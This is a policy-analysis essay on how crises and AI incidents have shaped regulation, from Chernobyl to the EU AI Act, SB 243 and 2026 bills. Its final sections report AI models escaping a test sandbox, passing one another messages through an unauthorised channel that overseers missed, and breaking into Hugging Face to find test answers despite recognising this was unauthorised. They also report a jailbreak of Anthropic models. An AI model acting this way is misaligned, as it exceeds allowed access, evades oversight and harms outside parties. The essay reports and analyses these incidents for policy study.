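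These cases are stronger evidence for preparing in advance than for hoping that a crisis will break a deadlock. Only the financial crisis led to a strong international response, and regulators in that field had already worked together for decades. Wilkinson and colleagues say that WannaCry produced "minimal international governance" but helped to clarify which cyberattacks states should regard as unacceptable. However, their footnote dates the relevant United Nations norms to 2015, two years before the attack. The deadliest of the three crises led to the weakest response relative to its size.

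None of the three fields was deadlocked in the way Wilkinson and colleagues believe AI is. The major powers were not competing for military advantage by taking more risks in banking or making viruses more infectious. Chernobyl, which Wilkinson and colleagues mention only briefly, is a closer match because it led Cold War rivals to sign a treaty, but that treaty did not limit how many reactors either side could build.

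Based on the financial case, they propose that governments draft treaties in advance, in parts that can be combined to suit the crisis, and agree on which AI risks are unacceptable before one occurs. They also recommend giving public AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, because officials who have to build an institution during a crisis will probably finish it too late.

### Coalitions inside countries

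International comparisons treat each government as a single actor, while coalition studies examine the groups within a country and often find that political advantage explains policy change better than new understanding does.

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 did Sweden no physical harm, but the country reacted strongly. The Social Democrats, then the largest party and in opposition, supported nuclear power and had resisted a referendum on it. They agreed to one about a week after the accident, with an election due that September. In March 1980, voters chose among three options, all of which would eventually end nuclear power. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for the phase-out but allowed the country to complete a programme of 12 reactors. Daniel Nohrstedt, who also led the 85-country study of disasters, attributes the party's reversal mainly to electoral strategy. The referendum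 kept a divisive issue out of the campaign, and the party's leaders did not need to change their minds about reactor safety.

Chernobyl was far worse than Three Mile Island and dropped fallout on Sweden itself, but it changed Swedish policy less. The government planned to close two reactors early, in 1995 and 1996, but abandoned the plan in 1991. Sweden had adopted a nuclear phase-out within about a year of Three Mile Island but never fully carried it out, and ten reactors were still running at the 2010 deadline.

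Disasters in Hungary helped a weaker coalition change water policy. Severe floods struck between 1998 and 2002, a dike failed, and a cyanide spill poisoned the Tisza river. Hungarian engineers had traditionally relied on dikes, but as national elections approached, a new regional coalition succeeded in getting floodplain restoration into water policy, to give the river room to spread. Elizabeth Albright studied the response through interviews with flood experts and a survey of 141 mayors, according to Duke University. Hungary was then a new democracy preparing to join the European Union, so outsiders were already gaining influence when the floods came. The floods may have led to much less change under the previous regime.

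The side in power can also exploit a shock. South Korea's dominant coalition, which favoured nuclear power, used external shocks to its advantage, although the coalition framework had led researchers to expect a different result. Later events moved policy in both directions. *The rise and fall of nuclear phase-out in South Korea* describes how, as concern about safety grew, Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power gave President Moon Jae-in a precedent for his own phase-out. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Europe ran short of energy, South Koreans began to see Germany as a warning. By June 2022, as *Seoul’s second U-turn on nuclear power will endure* (2022) reported, Moon's successor was reversing the policy. The belief that the economy depends on nuclear power had persisted throughout.

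There is little sign that these shocks brought the two sides closer. *Polarization and frames of advocacy coalitions in South Korea's nuclear energy policy* analysed 1,149 policy statements from four years of newspaper articles. It found that the coalitions were stable, became more polarised through external events and adapted their arguments to each event. The coalition framework predicts much the same for a dispute that is already bitter.

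Bargaining has sometimes mattered more than the shock. *Pathways to Dam Construction and Removal* compared four disputes over dams in South Korea and the United States. Shocks occurred in all four, but policy changed only where negotiated agreements followed. Allies matter too. Germany, Finland and France had similar levels of public support for nuclear power. Opponents in Germany and Finland joined larger movements or found a party to represent them, and largely succeeded in stopping new plants. French opponents had no such allies and failed.

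### Five recurring conditions

Five conditions recur in cases where a crisis led to an international agreement. For each condition, the table gives one case where it helped and one where it was present but little changed.

| Condition | Where it helped | Where it was present and little changed |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted institution already exists | Chernobyl: the IAEA could bring both Cold War blocs together | Three Mile Island: the same agency offered only voluntary reviews |
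| The cause is clear | Chernobyl: the fallout came from one known reactor | Fukushima: governments adopted a non-binding plan |
| Many countries suffer the harm | Financial crisis: all major economies lost money at once | COVID-19: nearly every country suffered, but the new treaty is weak |
| Major powers' interests align | Ozone: the United States and its largest producer both came to favour a treaty | COVID-19: every government wanted to end the pandemic, but rich countries bought up vaccines |
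| A solution is ready | Chernobyl: guidelines from 1984 became the basis of a convention | HFCs: a complete draft waited years for agreement |

HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs in many products, do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. An American-led proposal to reduce them was ready years before governments adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. No disaster forced the decision, which came when the main governments' interests aligned. The case is evidence that a ready solution is not enough by itself and that binding rules can be adopted without a crisis.

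No single condition is enough, and at least one, clear attribution, may not be necessary. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone hole, and the flights over Antarctica that produced strong evidence that CFCs were responsible were still in progress. The negotiators relied on the broader 1974 theory that CFCs deplete ozone. Their agreement suggests that governments can act without clear attribution if the other conditions are strong and the cost is bearable.

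Aligned interests are probably the most important condition and the hardest to test. In the vaccine example, governments' interests were arguably never aligned, because each wanted its own citizens to have the first doses. But any failure can be explained by saying that interests were not aligned. Unless researchers judge governments' interests before they know the outcome, they risk calling interests aligned whenever governments agree.

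Wilkinson and colleagues offer a slightly different list, which includes concentrated authority, meaning somebody can decide quickly without the usual vetoes. They prefer crises in fields such as finance, where people already respect the experts. They also stress that the harm should fall evenly across countries. When one country suffers more than its rivals, its government may blame them, and the rivals may see an advantage in its weakness.

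An AI accident today would only partly meet these conditions. Investigators can sometimes identify the cause quickly, as they did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But no international AI body yet has the technical staff, the authority and the trust of both Washington and Beijing that the IAEA had in 1986. A failure that froze payments in American and Chinese banks on the same day would give both governments a reason to cooperate. If it damaged only American banks, the response could instead begin with accusations against China.

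### How crises become case studies

Like the counts of past policy changes, all of this evidence is skewed toward crises that changed something, because those are the ones people remember. The United States had several nuclear accidents before Three Mile Island, some of them fatal. In 1961, for example, a small army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, but it became the standard example, and the earlier accidents rarely appear in discussions of AI. After Chernobyl, the strength of public reaction in European countries was likewise unrelated to how badly the radiation had affected them.

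Wilkinson and colleagues avoid the worst form of this problem by including a failure and choosing cases that differed in scale and response. But all three cases were famous worldwide emergencies, and less prominent warnings might show a different pattern. The 2014 Ebola outbreak, for instance, led to many calls for better international coordination but no new binding agreement. To support their statement that crises "frequently produce governance of some kind", they would need to count all serious crises, including forgotten ones, and define governance in a way that excludes minor adjustments.

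The five conditions also rest on very few cases. Five conditions that can each be present or absent allow 32 combinations, but there are only eight crises and treaties to compare here, so almost any plausible list would fit the successes reasonably well. The list was also compiled after it was known which crises had led to treaties, and it has not yet been tested on a crisis whose outcome was unknown.

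A fairer test would select the accidents first and look at the outcomes only afterwards. Nuclear researchers could take every accident above a fixed level on the international severity scale, record which conditions were present, and then check what governments adopted and enforced. AI researchers could still set up such a test before most of the serious accidents happen, if they first agree on a severity scale and have access to incidents that never made the news.

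## How AI events shaped policy from 2016 to 2025

By the end of 2025, governments had a decade of AI events to react to, though none was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. A program beat a champion at the board game Go, police arrested people whom facial recognition had wrongly identified, and teenagers killed themselves after confiding in chatbots. Political scientists have studied some of what governments did in those years. Most of their work covers the period before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and disasters and scandals play a small part in it.

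### Events in federal documents

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 documents that the US government published between 2016 and 2020 and later listed as its key strategic documents on AI. They run to about 2,300 pages and include strategies, technical reports, budget papers and statements of ethical principles. Schiff marked each paragraph that mentioned an event, a statistic, a policy problem or a solution, then sorted the events into two groups. "Traditional" events were technical advances, victories in games, military and geopolitical developments, adoption by industry or government, and concerns raised by experts. "Transformative" events were scandals, disasters and protests.

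Nearly 96% of the 274 mentions of events were of traditional events. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, but only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. The documents hardly mentioned biased facial recognition, sexist hiring software or self-driving car crashes, though all had made the news. They also rarely mentioned the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Officials paid attention mostly to events that made AI look powerful. One intelligence document, for example, noted that AI could outperform people at chess and Go.

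Of the 63 documents, 57 mentioned ethics, but it was the leading theme in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. Agencies often treated public trust as a way to get more people to use AI.

Schiff coded the documents alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed with him. His definition of a focusing event is much looser than Birkland's. An agency may respond to a scandal without mentioning it in a strategy. The documents come mainly from the executive branch, and scandals may have influenced legislators more.

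Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, had argued that high-profile incidents played "a key role" in AI policy. They cited an Illinois law on AI in job interviews, a California law that requires some bots to identify themselves, and resistance to an algorithm that Britain used to sort visa applications. These examples don't contradict Schiff's finding, because none is a federal strategy. But the Illinois law is a doubtful example, because nothing in its history suggests that an incident prompted it.

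### Early agreement in the American states

That history comes from *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), in which Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied why early state AI laws often had support from both parties. They invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021 and received 129 replies from 44 states. They also followed four cases of AI regulation through committee hearings, floor debates and votes.

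In the survey, 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most other Republicans preferred lighter oversight. The response rate was about 2%, so the sample may overrepresent legislators who already cared about AI.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can make an AI bill partisan: how its sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who lobbies, and which existing policy field the bill becomes attached to.

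The Idaho case shows how sponsors can avoid a partisan fight. In 2019, a Republican legislator proposed requiring that software used to decide which defendants to release before trial be free of racial bias. Opponents denied that such bias existed. Supporters then dropped the bias requirement and stressed transparency instead, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. One of the bill's main promoters was the trade association for bail insurance companies, which lose business when courts release people without bail.

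In 2019, Illinois passed a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI assesses their video interviews. The bill left committee without witnesses or debate and passed with support from both parties. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired.

In Colorado, insurance associations clashed with civil rights and consumer groups over a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill to pause police and school purchases of facial recognition was stricter, but it won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it.

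No disaster set off any of these bills, but a 2017 lawsuit did help in Idaho. It concerned algorithms that the state had used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. After a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about the lawsuit, some who had opposed the bail bill became interested. This comes close to learning between opponents, but the evidence is thin because the legislators showed interest rather than a lasting change of belief, and the sponsors also removed the clause that opponents disliked most.

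Jacobson and colleagues suspect that much of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a duty to notify people because it might head off stricter rules, while Democrats could accept it as a first step towards them. If so, agreement after an AI accident might last only while the proposed measures remain light. All four cases ended in a law, so they can't show how often partisanship stops a bill. Kim's *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* has a larger collection of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025.

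### Coalitions in China, the United States and Germany

Researchers have also begun to apply the advocacy coalition framework to AI. *The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025), a conference paper, uses discourse network analysis to study Chinese news reports from 2013 to 2023. In this method, researchers record which organisations take which positions in public and link those that agree. Groups of closely linked organisations may be coalitions.

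Technology companies and other non-governmental groups helped shape China's national AI plan of 2017, which concentrated on the domestic economy. As central and local governments became more involved, the dominant coalition's core aim changed from upgrading Chinese industry to leading the global governance of AI, in competition with the United States. The coalition framework treats such a change as rare, but it may not have required anyone to change their mind, because the officials who joined later could have brought the new aim with them. The paper reports no learning between coalitions, but Chinese news reports are a poor place to look for it because censors limit the disagreements that newspapers can print.

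Müller-Perron (2025) and a co-author coded the beliefs, resources and strategies of two US coalitions during Joe Biden's presidency. "Innovation regulationists" wanted minimal rules, and "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. The first group largely prevailed, which the study offers as an explanation for why binding federal rules remained scarce. The study does not report that either side learned from the other.

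In Germany, the debate over AI had not yet divided into two clear sides. In *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024) analysed 6,421 statements from parliamentary debates, government consultations and newspapers. Most organisations treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation, and ministries seldom looked beyond their own responsibilities. After an accident, the health ministry might therefore see a health problem and the economics ministry a problem of competitiveness.

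None of these studies documents one coalition learning from another after an AI event. This is only weak evidence that no such learning happened, because public statements are a poor guide to private beliefs. A better study would interview the same legislators, lobbyists and officials before and after an event.

### AlphaGo and South Korea's trillion won

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. Two days after the match ended, President Park Geun-hye told a hastily arranged meeting that AlphaGo had been a wake-up call, and her government promised to spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) on the country's AI industry by 2020, as HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* reported. According to Gizmodo, Park called South Korea "ironically lucky" to have learned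 the importance of AI in time.

The match shocked the public and officials, but it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because the organisers had scheduled it and it harmed nobody.

Some of the response was already under way before the match. On the day of the last game, ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reported that the science ministry had decided to speed up its work on an "intelligence information society" and would support a new research institute, due in the first half of the year. Gizmodo also reported that the institute was already being prepared before the match. Maeng's (2018) *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society* compares media expectations before and after the match. She argues that the phrase "AlphaGo shock" was vague enough for people with different aims to use it to support discussions they were already having.

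South Korea moved up the policy ladder from attention to an adopted spending plan in two days. The ministry also published an industry strategy, which a World Bank blog post describes as a response to public attention. A longer plan followed on 27 December 2016. *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* (Sung and Hwang, 2017) identifies it as a joint effort by several ministries. DataGovHub's *Republic of Korea AI Strategy* lists measures such as opening public data, promoting cloud computing and supporting companies that analyse data.

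Delivery of the spending plan was slower. About a year and a half after the match, South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quoted an economist who said investing in AI had become a government catchphrase only after the match. A computing professor saw little real change in the country's AI, although he thought government and business had at least begun to see its importance.

AlphaGo therefore shows that a shock can make a government promote a technology sooner and more publicly. It is weaker evidence that the technology itself advanced faster. The shock also did not determine the direction of policy, since South Korean officials already saw AI as a source of growth. Similarly, Republican legislatures in the United States responded to mass shootings by loosening gun laws, which they already wanted to do.

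China is a less certain second example. The government published its national AI plan in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, but that is a short time to write a national plan. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) points instead to China's success with 5G networks, which had encouraged faith in state investment, and to leaders' recognition that AI could be useful in many sectors. The match may have added urgency to a plan that was coming anyway.

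The Korean case is a warning for people who hope to frighten officials by showing them what AI can do, because an official who sees a powerful system may conclude that the country needs one.

### ChatGPT and the European rules

ChatGPT was also a display of capability rather than a disaster, but in Europe it led to stricter rules. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised the European Union's legislators, who were already working on an AI law.

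The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft classified AI systems by the risk of their intended use, so software for sorting job applicants would face more rules than a spam filter. A general-purpose model can do both tasks and many others, so it did not fit any one category.

National governments had begun to fill this gap before ChatGPT existed. Their negotiators discussed general-purpose AI from late 2021, and ministers adopted a common position covering it on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and too soon for its provisions to have been written in response. The position would have applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones, but it left the Commission to work out how.

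ChatGPT had more influence on the later stages of the Act. According to Gstrein and colleagues, the European Parliament's June 2023 version was the first to take full account of general-purpose AI. Several countries, including France, Germany and Italy, resisted Parliament's approach in the autumn, and negotiators settled the dispute in December after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and national governments gave final approval in May.

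The final text goes well beyond the position of December 2022. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. Those duties reflect other concerns as well as fear of catastrophe. Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Post-GPT Policy*, studied European policy documents and news articles from around the release of ChatGPT and found that they emphasised cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power, education and risks that occur at scale.

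This is the clearest case of a policy window among the four events. A bill was already before the legislature, specialists had identified the gap, and a popular product made it obvious to everyone else. The rules are binding and took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers under them until August 2026. The EU added a voluntary code of practice in 2025 to fill in the details. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (2026) treats the code as the second half of the EU's response.

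The contrast between South Korea and the EU suggests that the policies already in preparation matter more than the shock. South Korea accelerated an investment programme it was already preparing, while the EU strengthened a draft regulatory bill. The comparison is only suggestive, because AI was far more capable in 2023 than in 2016, and the EU had a long record of regulating technology companies.

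After ChatGPT's release, governments also set up a new kind of body to test frontier models. In April 2023, Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same week, inside the agency that sets technical standards. That agency had been developing a voluntary guide to managing AI risks since before ChatGPT, under a 2020 law, but there had been no official plan for a body to test frontier models. The events of 2022 and 2023 therefore influenced the creation of the institutes more than any other policy response.

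The two institutes also had little legal power, and neither could compel a company to hand over a model for testing. Center for American Progress' *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* describes the Biden administration's approach as a series of policy and discretionary measures, and a new president can reverse most of those alone. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration later renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Jacobson and colleagues cite as a sign of the shift in federal policy.

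### Sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

In October 2023, girls at high schools in Texas and New Jersey learned that boys had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. Three months later, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X. One of the Texas girls, Elliston Berry, was 14. She and her mother campaigned for a law with Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024.

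The Senate passed the bill unanimously that December, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, Melania Trump publicly supported it, and the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

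Most of these ideas predated the cases of 2023 and 2024. Representative Jackie Speier had introduced a federal bill against publishing real intimate images without consent in 2016. Virginia and California passed laws that covered sexual deepfakes in 2019, and Representative Joe Morelle had proposed a federal law on them before the school cases became known. Copyright law had required platforms to remove material on request since 1998. The cases of 2023 and 2024 do help explain when Congress acted and why it included AI.

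The Act fully reached the third step of the ladder but only partly reached the fourth. Prosecutors could use the criminal provisions immediately, but platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process. Civil liberties groups had warned that the short deadline for removing material would lead platforms to delete lawful material without checking it.

### Companion chatbots and SB 243

Companion chatbots are programs that act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one on Character.AI. Few people heard of the case until October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company.

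In January 2025, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, citing Setzer's death, and Garcia campaigned for it. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025.

SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. Families can sue over violations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, so at the end of 2025 it had been adopted but not yet enforced.

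Of the four events, this one is the most likely to have produced a proposal as well as hastened it. California's earlier bot law covered only bots that try to sell something or influence a vote, and Padilla wrote his bill after Garcia's lawsuit. But the bill's main measures (disclosure, warnings and referral to crisis services) were already used for other products, and New York had already adopted a similar requirement in its May 2025 budget.

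Legislators also weakened the bill by removing a requirement for independent audits, and some child-safety groups withdrew their support. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He argued that it might amount to a ban on minors' use of companion chatbots. Two deaths and two widely reported lawsuits led to warnings and procedures, but not to a limit on who could use the product.

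### Why victims seemed to move legislators faster

The US Congress acted first on harms that already had victims. By the end of 2025, it had passed a law against sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, but none that limited catastrophic risks from frontier models. The order was different elsewhere. The EU approved its rules on systemic risk a year before the Take It Down Act. California's SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, became law two weeks before SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* recounts that SB 53 and a weakened version of New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, succeeded while the White House was trying to block state rules on AI.

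| Measure | Event that preceded it | Adopted | Time between them | Legal force at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean investment plan | AlphaGo's victory, March 2016 | March 2016 | 2 days | None, since it was a spending plan |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | May 2024 | 18 months | In force, but without fines |
| Take It Down Act | Deepfakes in schools, October 2023 | May 2025 | 19 months | Criminal provisions in force |
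| SB 243 | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 months | In force from January 2026 |
| SB 53 | No single event | September 2025 | Not applicable | In force from January 2026 |

Counting from these events also makes the laws about victims look more responsive than they were. People whose intimate pictures had appeared online without their consent waited nine years after Speier's bill for a federal criminal law. In 2023, Belgian newspapers reported that a man had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, but no law comparable to SB 243 followed. The people police arrested because of faulty facial recognition were also identifiable victims, but federal strategies barely mentioned such cases.

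One proposed psychological explanation for the influence of victims is that people give more help to one named person than to a larger number of anonymous ones. But the effect is small on average across experiments, and most of those experiments concern charitable donations rather than legislative votes.

A named victim also has practical advantages. Garcia and Berry could describe what had happened, name the product or person responsible, and ask for a particular remedy. Legislators did not have to decide whether the harm was real, and the remedies were familiar, neither of which was true of limits on frontier models. Neither party owns child safety as an issue, so it also avoids at least one of the partisan triggers that Jacobson and colleagues describe.

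The companies' position probably mattered as much. Large platforms, including Meta and Snap, endorsed the Take It Down Act, which required little of them and did not restrict their main products. Rules on frontier models affect what AI developers build, and developers have the means to resist. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how industry could shape AI rules to its own benefit, and conclude in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that companies had gained extensive influence over the American debate on general-purpose AI.

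California allows a rough comparison between the two explanations, because the same governor decided on two pairs of bills. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to take precautions against catastrophe, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. In the chatbot pair, he vetoed the bill that might have kept children from using the chatbots and signed the one that requires warnings. Only the chatbot bills involved harm that had already occurred, yet in both pairs he signed the cheaper measure and vetoed the more restrictive one. Four decisions by one governor can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a rule's cost to the industry mattered more than whether anyone had already been hurt.

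## The AI incidents of 2026 and what governments did

The AI incidents of 2026 were closer than earlier ones to what supporters of limits on frontier AI had warned about. Models found serious flaws in widely used software, escaped from test environments and broke into outside companies. The US government went further in overseeing frontier AI than it ever had, but most of its measures were voluntary or short-lived. Officials and legislators had begun many of them before the incidents that appeared to prompt them.

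### Mythos and the June executive order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and at first gave access to about 50 organisations. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them to other partners.

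Mythos is the most likely trigger for the order, although Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that the model led the administration to accelerate existing efforts under Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Wiles and other officials discussed Mythos with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April. The Hugging Face breach can't explain the order, because the breach came about six weeks later.

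Opponents of regulation then weakened the order. An early, unsigned draft would have made government review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a later one asked for 90 days' access. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he did so after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the 30-day limit as a compromise between the administration's national security officials and its opponents of regulation. Mythos was therefore enough to make a reluctant administration act, but existing opponents of regulation still strongly influenced the result.

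Like AlphaGo, Mythos demonstrated what AI could do, and officials again wanted both the technology and protection from it. They had pressed Anthropic to let more federal agencies use Mythos to test their networks, and the order makes it easier for government offices and infrastructure operators to get such tools.

The administration soon went beyond voluntary measures. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) says Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned the Treasury secretary of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's new Fable 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, because he thought the flaw was too narrow to justify it. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had no way to block only foreign users, so it took the models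 offline everywhere. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic blocked the jailbreak.

This was the year's clearest example of a binding federal response to an AI safety problem. It needed no new law because the Commerce Department used its existing trade powers, but it lasted only 18 days. Four House members from both parties demanded to know its legal basis.

### The July breach

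In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Staff had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, which ran in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models got out and, on 11 July, broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Hugging Face shut them out two days later.

OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, traces the trouble to May, when AI agents began leaving one another messages through an unauthorised channel during training. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. They removed the messages without realising what they were, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, three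 days after Hugging Face had publicly announced the intrusion.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would partly explain why the models were so persistent. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and these accounted for 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the scoring system would demand more, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

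The models obtained some private data and many passwords and keys, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its own models had hacked three companies during security tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left those tests connected to the internet.

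### Whether "rogue" was the right word

Many news outlets reported that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". According to Common Dreams, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that the phrase confuses autonomy with a badly designed reward on a task that people had assigned. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* similarly argues that people had trained the models to find security weaknesses, set them a hacking test and removed safeguards that might have contained them. It holds whoever removed the safeguards responsible.

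Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. In a post on X, which Common Dreams also quoted, he argued that nobody had misused the AI and that "the AI itself was the attacker". On this view, a model that will break into a stranger's computers to pass a test is dangerous even if it isn't trying to escape or hurt anyone.

OpenAI's August account supports parts of both positions. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and continued anyway, so the models were not simply following instructions. But the conditions people had set up also mattered greatly, because the models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

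"Uninstructed" is more accurate than "rogue", because OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. The choice of word also affects which remedy seems appropriate. If the fault lay mainly in the test, the obvious remedies are better containment and liability for the company. If it lay in the models, containment would be a temporary fix, and governments would have more reason to supervise what companies train and use internally. "Rogue" also made a better headline, and soon appeared in coverage of a bill in Congress.

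### Three bills in three days

Three bills appeared in Congress between 21 and 23 July. Their sponsors had drafted or proposed all three before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach on 21 July, although news reports presented the bills as reactions to it.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them for testing before release. International Business Times UK's *US Lawmakers Push AI 'Kill Switch' After Horrifying 'Rogue' ChatGPT Incident* notes that he made the proposal before OpenAI's announcement and later cited the breach to support it. Hugging Face had already reported an attack by an unidentified AI agent on 16 July, so Warner could have known about the incident when he made the proposal, but not its source.

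Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) presents it as a response to OpenAI's admission. But the draft text, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, before anyone outside the companies knew of the attack. Lieu has also given another reason for the bill, arguing that Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument", the export controls on Anthropic, because no law provided anything better.

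The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. Companies would need to be able to slow down or shut off those systems, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

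It is doubtful whether the bill would have covered the breach. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were undergoing a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, but the text does not settle the question. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It largely exempts research and testing before release, so the breach fell into a grey area there too, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post summarising New York Times reporting. Both gaps show a drawback of writing rules before an accident, which is that drafters have to guess where it will happen. In both cases they expected the danger to come from AI in use rather than AI under test.

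The third bill, from six House members of both parties, would require independent security audits. It is almost certainly the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed from a draft they released on 4 June. That draft already included twice-yearly audits and reports of serious incidents. Parekh traces the work back to the day in April when Anthropic announced Mythos. Mythos may therefore have influenced the proposal more than the breach did, although Obernolte and Trahan had presumably been thinking about AI for some time if they began drafting that day.

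The breach did not get any of these bills to a vote. The House Science Committee approved the parts of the June draft within its remit of research funding and technology, but the FRONTIER Act went to a different committee and had not received a hearing by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Parekh recounts that Lieu wanted his bill to pass in 2026 but could not attract enough interest, and that the chairman of the committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act did not expect a vote before 2027.

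### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI changed its practices faster than Congress could change the law. It deactivated the internal research model mainly responsible for the attack, isolated its tests more strictly and moved staff to security and safety work. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on the models it was preparing for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, at what the company called significant cost.

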